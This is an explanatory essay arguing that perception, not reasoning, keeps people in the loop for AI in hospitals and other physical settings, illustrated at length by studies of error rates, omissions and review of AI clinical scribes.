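# Perception as a Limit on Autonomous AI in Physical Institutions

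## What the claim is and how it can be tested

In artificial intelligence, perception means turning sound, images or documents into correct facts about a situation, and reasoning means drawing conclusions or choosing actions from facts already given. A receptionist at a doctor's surgery does both in a few seconds. When a man comes in for a routine blood test, she perceives that he is grey and sweating and has a hand on the desk to steady himself. She then reasons that he cannot sit in the queue for forty minutes, and goes to fetch a nurse. The reasoning is easier to hand to a machine. Any current chatbot told that "a man in his sixties is grey, sweating and unsteady at the front desk" will reply that he needs medical help at once. But nobody at the desk types that description, and the man says only that he has come for his blood test.

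AI models now do very well on tests of reasoning, but the questions in those tests mostly arrive as clean text with the relevant facts already picked out. In hospitals, police forces, warehouses and shops, and on roads, the facts are spread across speech, gestures, scenes and patchy records, and somebody has to notice what matters before anyone can reason about it. The claim is therefore that people will stay "in the loop" in such places for longer than the reasoning scores suggest. Being in the loop means that a person must check, approve or complete what an AI system does before it takes effect. The claim is harder to refute than it looks because it predicts a delay, so any year in which people are still at work seems to confirm it.

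The line between perception and reasoning is also less sharp than the receptionist example suggests. A system that hears "fifteen grams" in a conversation about a drug sold in milligrams can use what it has learned about doses to correct the error, so good reasoning makes up for some bad perception. And software that missed the sweating will give calm, well-argued, wrong advice, and a reader could not tell from the advice whether perception or reasoning had failed. A practical way to separate them is to measure the perception gap, which is the difference between a system's score on a task given as clean text and its score on the same task given as sound or images. Suppose a system answers 95% of questions correctly from typed notes of some consultations and 80% from recordings of them. Perception then accounts for 15 percentage points, and that figure doesn't depend on where one draws the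 line between hearing and thinking.

### How sound and images reach a model

A language model computes on sequences of vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector. A multimodal model, which takes images, audio or video as well as text, also needs a way to turn a photograph or a sound wave into vectors.

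Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* lists the usual steps in speech recognition. The software samples the microphone's signal at a fixed rate, perhaps 16,000 times a second, and boosts the higher frequencies, which matter for consonants. It cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, and measures the strength of each frame at different pitches. A neural network trained on recordings paired with correct transcripts then processes the result. Much of this comes from twentieth-century telephone companies' work on how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it. The early steps therefore keep the information needed to recognize words, but they may lose a wheeze or a second person murmuring in the corner, depending on choices that engineers made for another purpose.

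In many products, a speech recogniser produces a transcript, and a separate language model works from the transcript alone. Tone, hesitation and the speaker's identity are lost unless the recogniser marks them. Other models take the audio vectors directly and can, in principle, use all the information they contain.

The software commonly cuts an image into small squares called patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and makes one vector from each patch and its position. An image 224 pixels wide and high, for years a standard size, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. If a camera covers a waiting room six metres across and the picture is shrunk to that size, a face 15 centimetres wide covers fewer than six pixels across, about a third of a patch's width. The man's grey skin is lost before any reasoning begins. If the picture is 2,000 pixels wide, the same face is 50 pixels across. Current models accept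 large images, and some can crop a picture to examine part of it again, but somebody still chooses the resolution, camera position and frame rate, usually with the computing bill in mind.

### Who counts as being in the loop

A system is autonomous in a task when its output takes effect without a person checking that case. The same system can therefore be autonomous in one task and not in another. Software that drafts a clinical note for a doctor to sign is not autonomous. Software that files the note itself is autonomous, even if a manager reads fifty notes a month, because the manager is checking the system's overall performance rather than each patient's note.

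In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, a yearly review of his own forecasts, Brooks (2026) uses the label "hemming and hawing" for technologies that appear to run without human intervention but are helped by people whom the companies never disclose. His main example is driverless taxis. Another is food-delivery robots. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks counts at least three people in each delivery: one who loads the robot, the customer who unloads it, and a remote operator who can take over when something goes wrong. Only the remote operator is there to make up for what the robot fails to see. The loader is there because the robot has no hands, which better cameras would not change.

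### Reasoning at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities kept improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

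Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a pharmacy or a custody desk. METR's tasks are also self-contained and well specified, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with a project. A two-hour task is one that a new hire with little background could do in two hours. The people METR pays to time the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where the raw material is already on a screen. Even in this kind of work, results are uneven. Newsroom America notes that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models showed weaker judgment on these tasks, which involved no sound or images, so a shortfall in real work is not by itself evidence that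 perception is the limit.

The physics result is cleaner. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from working theorists and gave them to AI agents without hints. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 with web search switched off. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the experts rechecked their own solutions and found the errors there. The team ran each agent only once, so a repeat might move a score by a problem or two.

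Each of those problems was a short written statement with a numerical answer. In two of them the wording left a convention open, and the team had to accept more answers. The only problem Astra missed, which every other agent also missed, asked for the equation behind a given curve. Chandra and colleagues compare it to the position of a researcher who must work out what produced slightly imprecise data. One miss is weak evidence, but they also remark more generally that a concrete calculation comes "only at a late stage in the scientific process", after people have settled what to ask, and that for now this keeps experts involved. Work in an emergency department has the same structure, except that its early stages take place in a corridor, with several people talking.

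### Why perception might be the harder part

The classic statement of the claim is in the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec wrote that programmers could get computers to match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests without much trouble, but that matching a one-year-old at seeing and moving about was very hard and perhaps impossible. He attributed this to evolution. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and they feel effortless because they run below awareness. Abstract thought is recent and feels hard, but it needs little computation. Moravec expected machines to catch up in perception and mobility as computing power became cheaper. His argument, now known as Moravec's paradox, therefore predicts which abilities will arrive later but not how much later.

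A second line of argument starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that people can recognize a familiar face among a thousand but cannot explain how. The economist David Autor's *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) applies this idea to automation. Ordinary programming requires someone to state the rules, so a task whose rules nobody can state cannot be programmed that way. That would explain why computers took over bookkeeping but not jobs that call for flexibility, judgment and common sense.

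Autor also named two ways round the obstacle. Engineers can rearrange the setting so that the task no longer requires the tacit skill, or they can let a machine learn from examples without anyone stating rules. He doubted that learning from examples would fully succeed. Chairs, for example, vary so much in shape that a list of features will not identify them, and people settle doubtful cases by considering whether someone could sit there comfortably. Machine learning has since handled speech and pictures far better than his doubt implied. His argument still applies where nobody has examples. Millions of people have labelled photographs of chairs, but a receptionist's glance at a man who says he is fine leaves no record of what she saw or why she stood up. A system cannot learn from such moments until someone starts recording them.

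In January 2018 Brooks published dated forecasts on robotics and AI. He has graded them in public every year since, concluding that they held up well but were a little too optimistic. He points out that a child of three or four can walk through a cluttered house on a first visit, manage the stairs, and open doors with unfamiliar handles. As of January 2026 no laboratory had shown a home robot that could find its way around a cluttered home and handle even a single step. In the July update Brooks found that nothing had changed, and he described the "homes" in humanoid-robot videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. He had forecast an expensive home robot no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035, and he now thinks both dates may be too early. He also wants an agent that keeps track of what has changed since yesterday and what has stayed the same, which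 he considers necessary for any system that looks after vulnerable people.

Brooks has a stake in the matter. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and venture capitalists it asked for funding have questioned the point of them because they think humanoids will soon take over most human jobs. A more serious problem is that his evidence mainly concerns whether robots are embodied, while what the receptionist does when she looks up depends on being situated. Brooks has distinguished the two since 1991. A situated machine responds to the here and now of the world, not to an abstract description of it. An embodied machine has a body whose actions feed straight back into its own sensations. A talking face with cameras and microphones that responds well to the person in front of it is situated but barely embodied. Brooks's main complaint about current robots is that their training ignores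 forces and inertia and their hands have almost no sense of touch.

Brooks concedes that learning from data has "transformed, in spectacular ways" both speech recognition and image labelling, and admits that this surprised him. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) lists mature mapping software and real-time detection of people and their poses among the reasons why this is a golden age for putting robots to work. So the best-known living sceptic supports the narrow claim about perception only in part. Much of what he says better fits a rival explanation, that having a body is the hard part.

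### The replies

Perception may be improving as fast as reasoning. Large networks and large datasets improved both, and a multimodal model uses one network for both, so a better model is likely to see and hear better too. Someone who followed Moravec in the early 2000s would have written off dictation, which is now an ordinary phone feature. The past twenty years support this argument for average conditions, but less so for bad ones, because a system can improve steadily on clear recordings while speech in a noisy ward stays about as hard to recognise as before. The 2026 vision tests matter here for the same reason.

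Another reply is that institutions will change to suit the machines, as in Autor's rearranged setting. This produces controlled input, which is input made easy for a machine by fixing the camera, form, lighting or layout in advance. A doctor's surgery that doesn't trust software to see whether someone is ill can have every visitor sit in a chair that takes their pulse and blood pressure. Parcel companies have already done something similar. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and the suction grippers that lift them developed together, until suction became the easiest and fastest way to grab the packages.

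Brooks also supplies the best counterexample. In 2018 he expected some major city to close a district to human drivers by the early 2030s, leaving it to driverless cars. By July 2026, he reports, no city except perhaps Singapore had considered the idea. A parcel company can choose its own packaging, but a city that wanted to clear its streets of human drivers would have to persuade everyone who drives there. Emergency departments are more like the street because they cannot choose who comes in or in what state, while a pathology laboratory that receives numbered tubes is more like the depot. Rearrangement would probably go quickly in some parts of a hospital and hardly at all in others.

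Alternatively, something other than perception may hold automation back. Where the law requires a licensed person's signature, that person is still needed however well the machine sees. Physical work also requires the ability to act. Software at the front desk could detect that the man was about to fall and still be unable to catch him. Cost is harder to separate from perception. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make money, but some of those interventions consist of a person looking at a camera image and confirming what it shows. In those cases, imperfect perception causes the cost.

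Slow adoption is the rival explanation that would make the evidence hardest to interpret. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change each run at their own speed, and that people keep confusing them. Software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, even though copies cost nothing. The free operating system Linux dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012. Hardware takes longer, and reshaping an economy has taken more than fifty years of continuous deployment. If adoption is this slow, many people will still be in the loop in 2040 for reasons unrelated to perception, and the perception claim will look confirmed even if it is false. His cases are an imperfect match, though, because a single update can put a better speech model on a phone that a clinic already owns, and the clinic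 may have to change very little to use it.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 disagreed widely about AI progress, but much of their disagreement was about work that involves no perception. Mowshowitz (2026), who expects fast progress, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's study of research at Anthropic shows progress roughly doubling in speed with no clear bottleneck. He thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, may be less than a year away. Ramez Naam (2026), who expects slower progress, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside the companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times longer than those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times longer than Google's. On the same comparison,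 the task lengths in *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 forecast, are too long by a factor of more than 100.

Both are writing about research inside AI companies, where the raw material is code, logs and documents. If Naam is right, models fail at real work because it is messy, even when it requires no listening or looking. Someone who found a similar shortfall in a hospital would have to rule out messiness as the cause before attributing it to perception.

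Forecasts about physical work differ even more. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, has said that it could generate $30 trillion in revenue. Brooks forecasts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. These forecasts are about hands, and perception is only one of the factors involved.

### What a reviewer is worth

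Small differences in perceptual accuracy become large ones when a case depends on many facts. Suppose 20 facts matter in a consultation, and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 99.9% accuracy per fact, the chance is about 98%.

Whether to keep a person checking then depends on money, or on harm expressed as money. A reviewer is worth keeping while

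error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of the review.

Suppose the reviewer catches half the faulty cases.

| Each fact correct | Cases with no error | Worth of a review, $100 per error | Worth of a review, $10,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | about $9 | about $910 |
| 99.9% | 98% | about $1 | about $99 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | about 10 cents | about $10 |

Three minutes of review by someone who costs $60 an hour comes to $3. If each error costs $100, that review pays for itself at 99% accuracy per fact and loses money at 99.9%, with break-even at about 99.7%. If each error costs $10,000, it pays for itself in every row. So when mistakes are expensive enough, a system can cut its perception errors a hundredfold and still be worth reviewing. People would probably stop reviewing low-stakes cases long before dangerous ones. Cases with more facts are also more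 likely to contain an error. At 99.9% accuracy per fact, a case with 100 facts is error-free only 90% of the time.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, and they seldom are. A loud room, a cheap microphone or an unfamiliar accent causes many errors in the same conversation. Suppose nine cases in ten are perfect, and in the tenth, recorded in bad conditions, each fact has a 90% chance of being right. The average per fact is still 99%, but now 91% of cases are free of errors, and 88% of the bad-condition cases contain a mistake. At $100 per error, a review is worth about $44 on those cases and nothing on the rest. If the software can detect bad conditions, it makes sense to send only those cases to a person, which removes most of the reviewing without any improvement in perception. If it cannot, the errors repeatedly affect the same people, such as patients with slurred speech or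 a strong accent, even though the average accuracy is high.

The assumption that reviewers catch half of the mistakes is also shaky. A reviewer who sees only the draft can spot a dose that makes no sense, but can't spot a relevant fact that somebody said and the draft omits. If reviewers caught only a tenth of the mistakes, the value of the review would fall from $9 to less than $2. Reviewers also tend to pay less attention as mistakes become rare, so the share they catch falls as the system improves. The formula also gives every fact the same dollar value, although missing an allergy is far more serious than missing a holiday in Spain.

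### Three questions for every case

The best way to test whether perception limits a system is to give it the same cases twice, once as recordings or images and once as accurate written descriptions, and see whether it does worse with the recordings or images. An error rate from recordings alone doesn't separate mishearing from bad judgment. It also helps to know how often people get the same facts wrong, because receptionists miss things too, and an employer will compare the software with its staff.

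*Is that loss what keeps people involved?* One test is to suppose the system had a perfect written account of the scene and ask whether the person would still have something to do. If the person would still be needed to provide a legally required signature or lift a patient, perception isn't the limit. Where companies already employ remote helpers or reviewers, how those people spend the day is better evidence than the imagined case. They may be telling the machine what it is looking at, or they may be doing work unrelated to perception, such as closing car doors.

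*Is the gap closing more slowly than reasoning improves?* Answering this requires results from at least two dates, and the answer can depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio, both of which are valid. If errors on clean text fall from 10% to 2% while errors on recordings of the same cases fall from 20% to 8%, the difference narrows from 10 percentage points to 6, but the error rate on recordings goes from twice the rate on text to four times. For the person checking the system's work, the 8% matters most, because the value of a review depends on the errors that remain, not on how well the system would have done with clean text.

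## Clinical scribes: from a consultation to a written note

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Doctors like scribes because typing notes takes up time in appointments and evenings. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports that NHS organisations in England have instructions to set them up "at pace". Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports that the health service there now uses 27 different scribes. Scribes are a good place to start on perception because the recording preserves all of the software's input, so an auditor can compare it with the note to find what the software omitted or invented.

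### From the room to the signed note

Clinical scribes work from a conversation recorded by a phone or desk microphone. Maxim Topaz, who studies nursing and data science at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that scribes can document only what somebody says aloud. They miss examination findings that a doctor doesn't mention and anything a patient conveys without words. If a doctor presses on an abdomen and finds it rigid, that may be the most important fact of the visit, but the microphone picks up only a grunt. Doctors can describe their findings aloud, but few would say "smells of alcohol" in front of the patient.

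Using a scribe may also change what patients say. Healthwatch, England's patient watchdog, commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. It found that 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 23% were if the subject was domestic abuse. If a patient withholds something because of the scribe, neither the scribe nor the doctor hears it.

Next the software works out who is speaking, and it can attribute a correct statement to the wrong person. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) gives examples from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. One draft listed an anxiety drug as the patient's when the patient's spouse was taking it, and another attributed the clinician's remark about side effects to the patient. Interpreters' errors can also end up in the note. In simulated visits reported in *Propagation of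 Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes included 11 and 12 of an interpreter's 20 errors. Of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient's words, one scribe kept 8 and the other kept all 10. A clinician who needs an interpreter would struggle to catch these errors.

The next step is transcription. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that at a Dutch-language cardiology clinic, the stomach drug pantoprazole came out as *plantenzorg*, "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol as "patient reports no fun". A clinician would notice those errors before signing the note. In England, a scribe dropped the "null" from a patient's test result of "null demyelination", so the patient heard that they had nerve damage of the kind that underlies multiple sclerosis. Stanciuc blames the scribe for the omission, but the finished text doesn't show whether the speech recognition missed the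 word or the summary cut it.

A language model then condenses perhaps two thousand spoken words into a few hundred. It sorts them under headings: history for what the patient reports, examination for what the clinician finds, then assessment and plan. The heading affects what an entry means, since "knee swollen" is the patient's account under history but the clinician's observation under examination. The model also has to decide which remarks matter, which the speaker took back, and whether "we'll get an ECG" describes a plan or something already done.

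Finally, the doctor reads the draft, edits it and signs. *For the record*, a review of the research, reports that editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note in simulations. The doctor was in the room and may remember what the microphone missed, but by the end of a clinic has to remember every patient seen that day.

### A census of 565 notes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of scribe errors. The team ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, called A, B and C. In 57, British clinicians saw actors playing patients. Another 45 came from a public collection of American clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40, planting traps in 30 of them. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation, using two templates, which brought the total across all three scribes to 565. None of the scribes had access to patient records.

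AI models both proposed and checked the errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, eleven times to look for a known kind of failure and once to look for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked each of those against the full transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 errors in 177 notes (31.3% of the notes).

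Two clinicians checked samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 failures that the panel had accepted, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But they also upheld all 13 rejected candidates that the team had mixed in. Either the panel was too strict or clinicians tend to agree with anything that looks like a flagged error. Because the two clinicians accepted 45 of 46 items, this check can't distinguish between the two explanations.

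The 618 include repeats, because several passes could find the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that about 265 are distinct. By a written clinical rubric, about three quarters of the 618 could plausibly have affected a patient's care or safety.

The largest group, 111 failures, involved allergies and medication. One note halved a paracetamol dose. Another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. A further 93 failures were invented names or sexes. One patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In such cases the software filled a gap in the sound with something specific instead of leaving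 a blank. A system linked to a patient record would already have the patient's name and the date of the visit. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, the share of notes with a failure drops from 31.3% to 24.8%.

Scribes B and C also wrote up physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultations were telephone calls. In one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet Scribe C's note had a physical-examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues found 42 failures of this type, about 13 of them distinct, in ten consultations. They had no reliable record of which other consultations were remote, so nobody knows how often scribes make this error in telephone consultations. The software may have recorded the patient's description of the rash accurately, but it put the description under a heading that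 implies a clinician had seen the rash.

Existing classifications had no category for one failure, in which a scribe recorded a treatment that the clinician had taken back. The clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and then said: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B also recorded the splint as given. All 11 findings come from this one consultation, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. But people often correct themselves when they talk, and a scribe that takes the first version as final will make this mistake again.

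### Mishearing or bad summarizing

Scribe A received the consultations as text, while Scribes B and C received them as audio, so comparing them seems like a good way to measure a perception gap.

| Scribe | Input | Notes | Notes with a failure | Failures per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | transcript | 282 | 21.3% | 0.45 |
| B | replayed audio | 141 | 40.4% | 1.53 |
| C | replayed audio | 142 | 42.3% | 1.94 |

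Part of the gap of about 20 percentage points has nothing to do with hearing. The three scribes are different products with different models and templates, and Fox and colleagues decline to rank them. Of Scribe C's 275 failures, 71 were either calendar dates that the software had worked out from words such as "yesterday" or telephone conversations written up as examinations. Both mistakes can happen without a misheard word. Without the invented names, sexes and dates, Scribe A's share of faulty notes falls to about 18% and Scribe C's to about 30%. The gap in the share of candidate errors that reviewers upheld also shrank, from 4.5-fold to 1.2-fold, when the team repeated the review with a more lenient instruction.

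Scribe A's failures are easier to interpret because it never processed any sound, so none of the 128 can come from mishearing. In 53 of them, it left out a diagnosis the clinician had stated, such as gastroenteritis, but kept the advice that followed from it. Its failures also include the thumb splint and six distorted diabetes test results. Summarizing alone causes failures in about one in five of Scribe A's notes.

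Some errors in the other two products look like mishearing. The skin cream Cetraben appeared in the notes as cetirizine, an antihistamine, and a temperature that a patient had taken at home appeared among the vital signs as 13.7°C. It is unknown how many of the 490 failures from Scribes B and C were due to mishearing, because none of the scribe studies discussed here ran the same product on both the audio and a correct transcript.

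### How the counting method changes the count

To see how much their strictness mattered, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again, using the same evidence and settings but a different instruction. The original instruction was to reject any candidate error that could defensibly be rejected. The new one was to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, however minor.

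| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

One change of wording raised the share of candidate errors that the model upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. The lenient reviewer kept everything that the strict panel had kept. Switching to a different company's model under the same strict wording doubled the share of notes judged faulty. A vendor's claim that 5% of its notes contain errors is therefore close to meaningless unless the vendor also publishes how it counted them. The strict figure seems more useful for deciding whether doctors could stop reading drafts, because it excludes quibbles about headings and style and still covers more than a quarter of notes.

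A strict standard also changes which errors are counted. The panel upheld 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses but only 6.1% of the alleged omissions. It can check a dose in the note against the transcript, but to call something an omission it must judge what the note should have contained. That probably explains much of why omissions made up only 23.1% of failures in this census, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits with human reviewers, although those audits covered other products.

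It is hard to tell whether scribes are improving because studies use different methods. Taylor's physicians found omissions in 18% of notes from the summer of 2024. Fox and colleagues, using two AI models as judges, found them in 15.4% of notes from the summer of 2026, with a margin of error from 12% to 19%. That might be slight progress, no progress, or a difference between how doctors and AI models judge notes. Asgari and colleagues (2025), whose work has ties to a vendor, counted errors by the sentence. Fox and colleagues report that 50 doctors in that study reviewed 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. The doctors also found that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts had been wrongly left out. If errors fell at random, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would put invented content in about 31% of 25-sentence notes.

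Both of these counts use the transcript as the standard, so if the doctor saw a tremor and nobody mentioned it, a note without the tremor passes as complete. In Taylor's survey, physicians instead reported whether the draft left out anything they would have written themselves. Their answers can reflect things they saw, but depend on their memory of the visit.

### Doctors' notes have errors too

Ashok Reddy and colleagues (2026), working with the US Veterans Health Administration, gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. Raters who did not know which notes came from software scored them out of 50, and people did better in all five cases. The gap was widest in a back-pain visit with background noise, where people averaged 43.8 and the scribes 20.3, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). In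 a chest-pain visit, the scores were 42.2 and 34.8. The scribes lost the most points on thoroughness (HealthDay, 2026).

The people worked from the same recordings as the software, so they had no advantage from seeing the patient. The noisy visit is therefore the closest these studies come to a fair comparison of hearing, and people easily outperformed the software. However, there was only one such visit, so nobody can separate the effect of the noise from that of the case. The scale, a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, is also unreliable. Fox and colleagues note that when Walker and colleagues (2017) had raters score 220 emergency department notes twice, the correlation between the two scores was 0.07, barely better than chance.

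A smaller Australian study, *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), used the same scale and had the opposite result. GPs saw four simulated patients while four AI scribes listened. The GPs' notes averaged 38 out of 50 and the scribes' between 40 and 45, a difference that could be chance. The GPs had to type while running the consultation, as doctors do in practice, whereas the Veterans note-takers only had to listen and write. Both results may be right, since a person concentrating on a recording could write better notes than the software even if a busy doctor does not.

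The raters also marked the GPs down for "hallucination", or invented content, which the study defined as anything the transcript could not confirm. One GP had recorded a high body mass index when the conversation mentioned only the patient's weight. Another had listed a liver function test after saying "let's get some blood tests done". But the doctors presumably knew what they intended to order, and one of them could see the patient. The rule was meant to catch software inventing content, but it also penalized doctors for using unspoken knowledge that scribes lack.

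The same problem affects the best-known human baseline. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues summarize, Palm and colleagues (2025) used a single yes-or-no question and found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Some of the 20% is probably real error, since doctors misremember and copy old text forward, but some may be things the doctor knew and did not say. If so, the true gap between software and doctors is wider than 11 points. I would still not put much weight on either percentage.

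### A scribe with a camera

A camera should help if scribes omit things because they only hear the consultation. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Flinders University in Australia, tested this with medication histories, in which a pharmacist goes through a patient's drugs one by one. Ten pharmacists acted out 110 of these interviews while wearing Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, which film what the wearer sees. The team used ten recordings to refine its instructions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then tested the model on the other 100, once with the video and once with only the sound.

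The model got 98% of 2,160 facts right with video and 81% with sound alone. Omissions fell from 358 with sound alone to 10 with video. Nearly all the gain came from details printed on the packet. The model got a drug's strength and form right 97% of the time with video and 28% without, because people rarely read out "modified-release, 30 milligrams" when the box is in front of them. It scored 99% either way on the reason for taking each drug, which people do say aloud.

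Adding video greatly reduced omissions on a task that depends on labels. Wrong entries fell much less, from 52 to 36, a drop that could be due to chance. Even with video, the model recorded nine wrong dates of birth, turned a 145 mg tablet into a 160 mg one and entered a prawn allergy as no known allergies. The test conditions also favoured the video version. The medicine packets were present in every interview, the labels were new, the light was mostly good, and the team had tuned its instructions for video but not for sound alone. No study here tested whether a scribe could notice that a patient has lost weight since the spring, which is very different from reading a box that someone holds up.

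### In real clinics

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025), the largest controlled test of scribes in practice, mainly measured time and treated accuracy as a secondary question. It randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing product called Nabla, or their usual way of working for two months from November 2024. Compared with the control group, Nabla cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5%, and DAX cut it by 1.7%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Physicians using either product reported less strain, though the trial was not designed to settle that. On a five-point scale of how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, they gave average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, roughly "occasionally". They reported one mild harm to a patient.

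Given the choice, these physicians used the scribe in only about a third of their visits. The trial's summary doesn't explain why, but the 9.5% time saving suggests that reading and correcting the notes takes up much of the time saved on typing.

In Taylor's pilot, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and rated 356 of the drafts on a short form. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and real information that the software had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. Most errors were mild, but in 19 notes (5.3%) the physician judged that an uncorrected error could cause serious harm. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. The physicians were volunteers and early adopters. They rated notes from their own visits, typically about four hours later,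 so they may have missed some omissions because they had forgotten the same details.

Doctors who use scribes tend to like them but still see errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British GPs, found that 141 were already using one. Of those, 80% said it saved time on documentation and 55% rated its notes better than their standard ones, but 32% reported errors often or always.

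Patients sometimes notice errors that doctors miss. The watchdog Healthwatch collected 44 stories from the public, including one from a health professional who spotted a wrong diagnosis in the summary of their own appointment. These people chose to write in, so their stories can't be used to estimate an error rate, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians. Stanciuc describes another Healthwatch case, in which a scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed the drug. Such a sentence reads well, and a doctor at the end of a long day could easily sign it.

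### Whether the signature catches the errors

Nearly all these studies end by recommending careful review, but hardly anyone has measured whether it happens. Fox and colleagues did not test what a signing clinician would catch. The nearest evidence concerns drafted messages rather than notes. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages, four of which contained serious errors. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty replies unedited, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports. One reply treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five physicians noticed. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty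 drafts on average, and 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

The patient's message was on the screen in plain text, so perception played no part in those misses. The physicians had stopped checking carefully, perhaps because 14 of the 18 drafts were fine.

Human review worked better on notes produced by speech-recognition software. *For the record* reports that it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. One plausible reason for the difference is that speech-recognition errors tend to be obvious, such as "plant care" in a list of heart drugs, while a language model's mistakes appear in fluent prose, which would make them harder for a reviewer to notice.

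As a rough estimate, if 5.3% of drafts contain a potentially serious error, about 400 of the 7,545 notes in Taylor's pilot would have one. Reviewers who missed two thirds of these notes would sign about 270, and reviewers as good as those who checked the speech-recognition notes would sign about 50. The true figure for scribes probably lies between the two, because a doctor who was in the room has an advantage over Biro's physicians, who had never met the patient.

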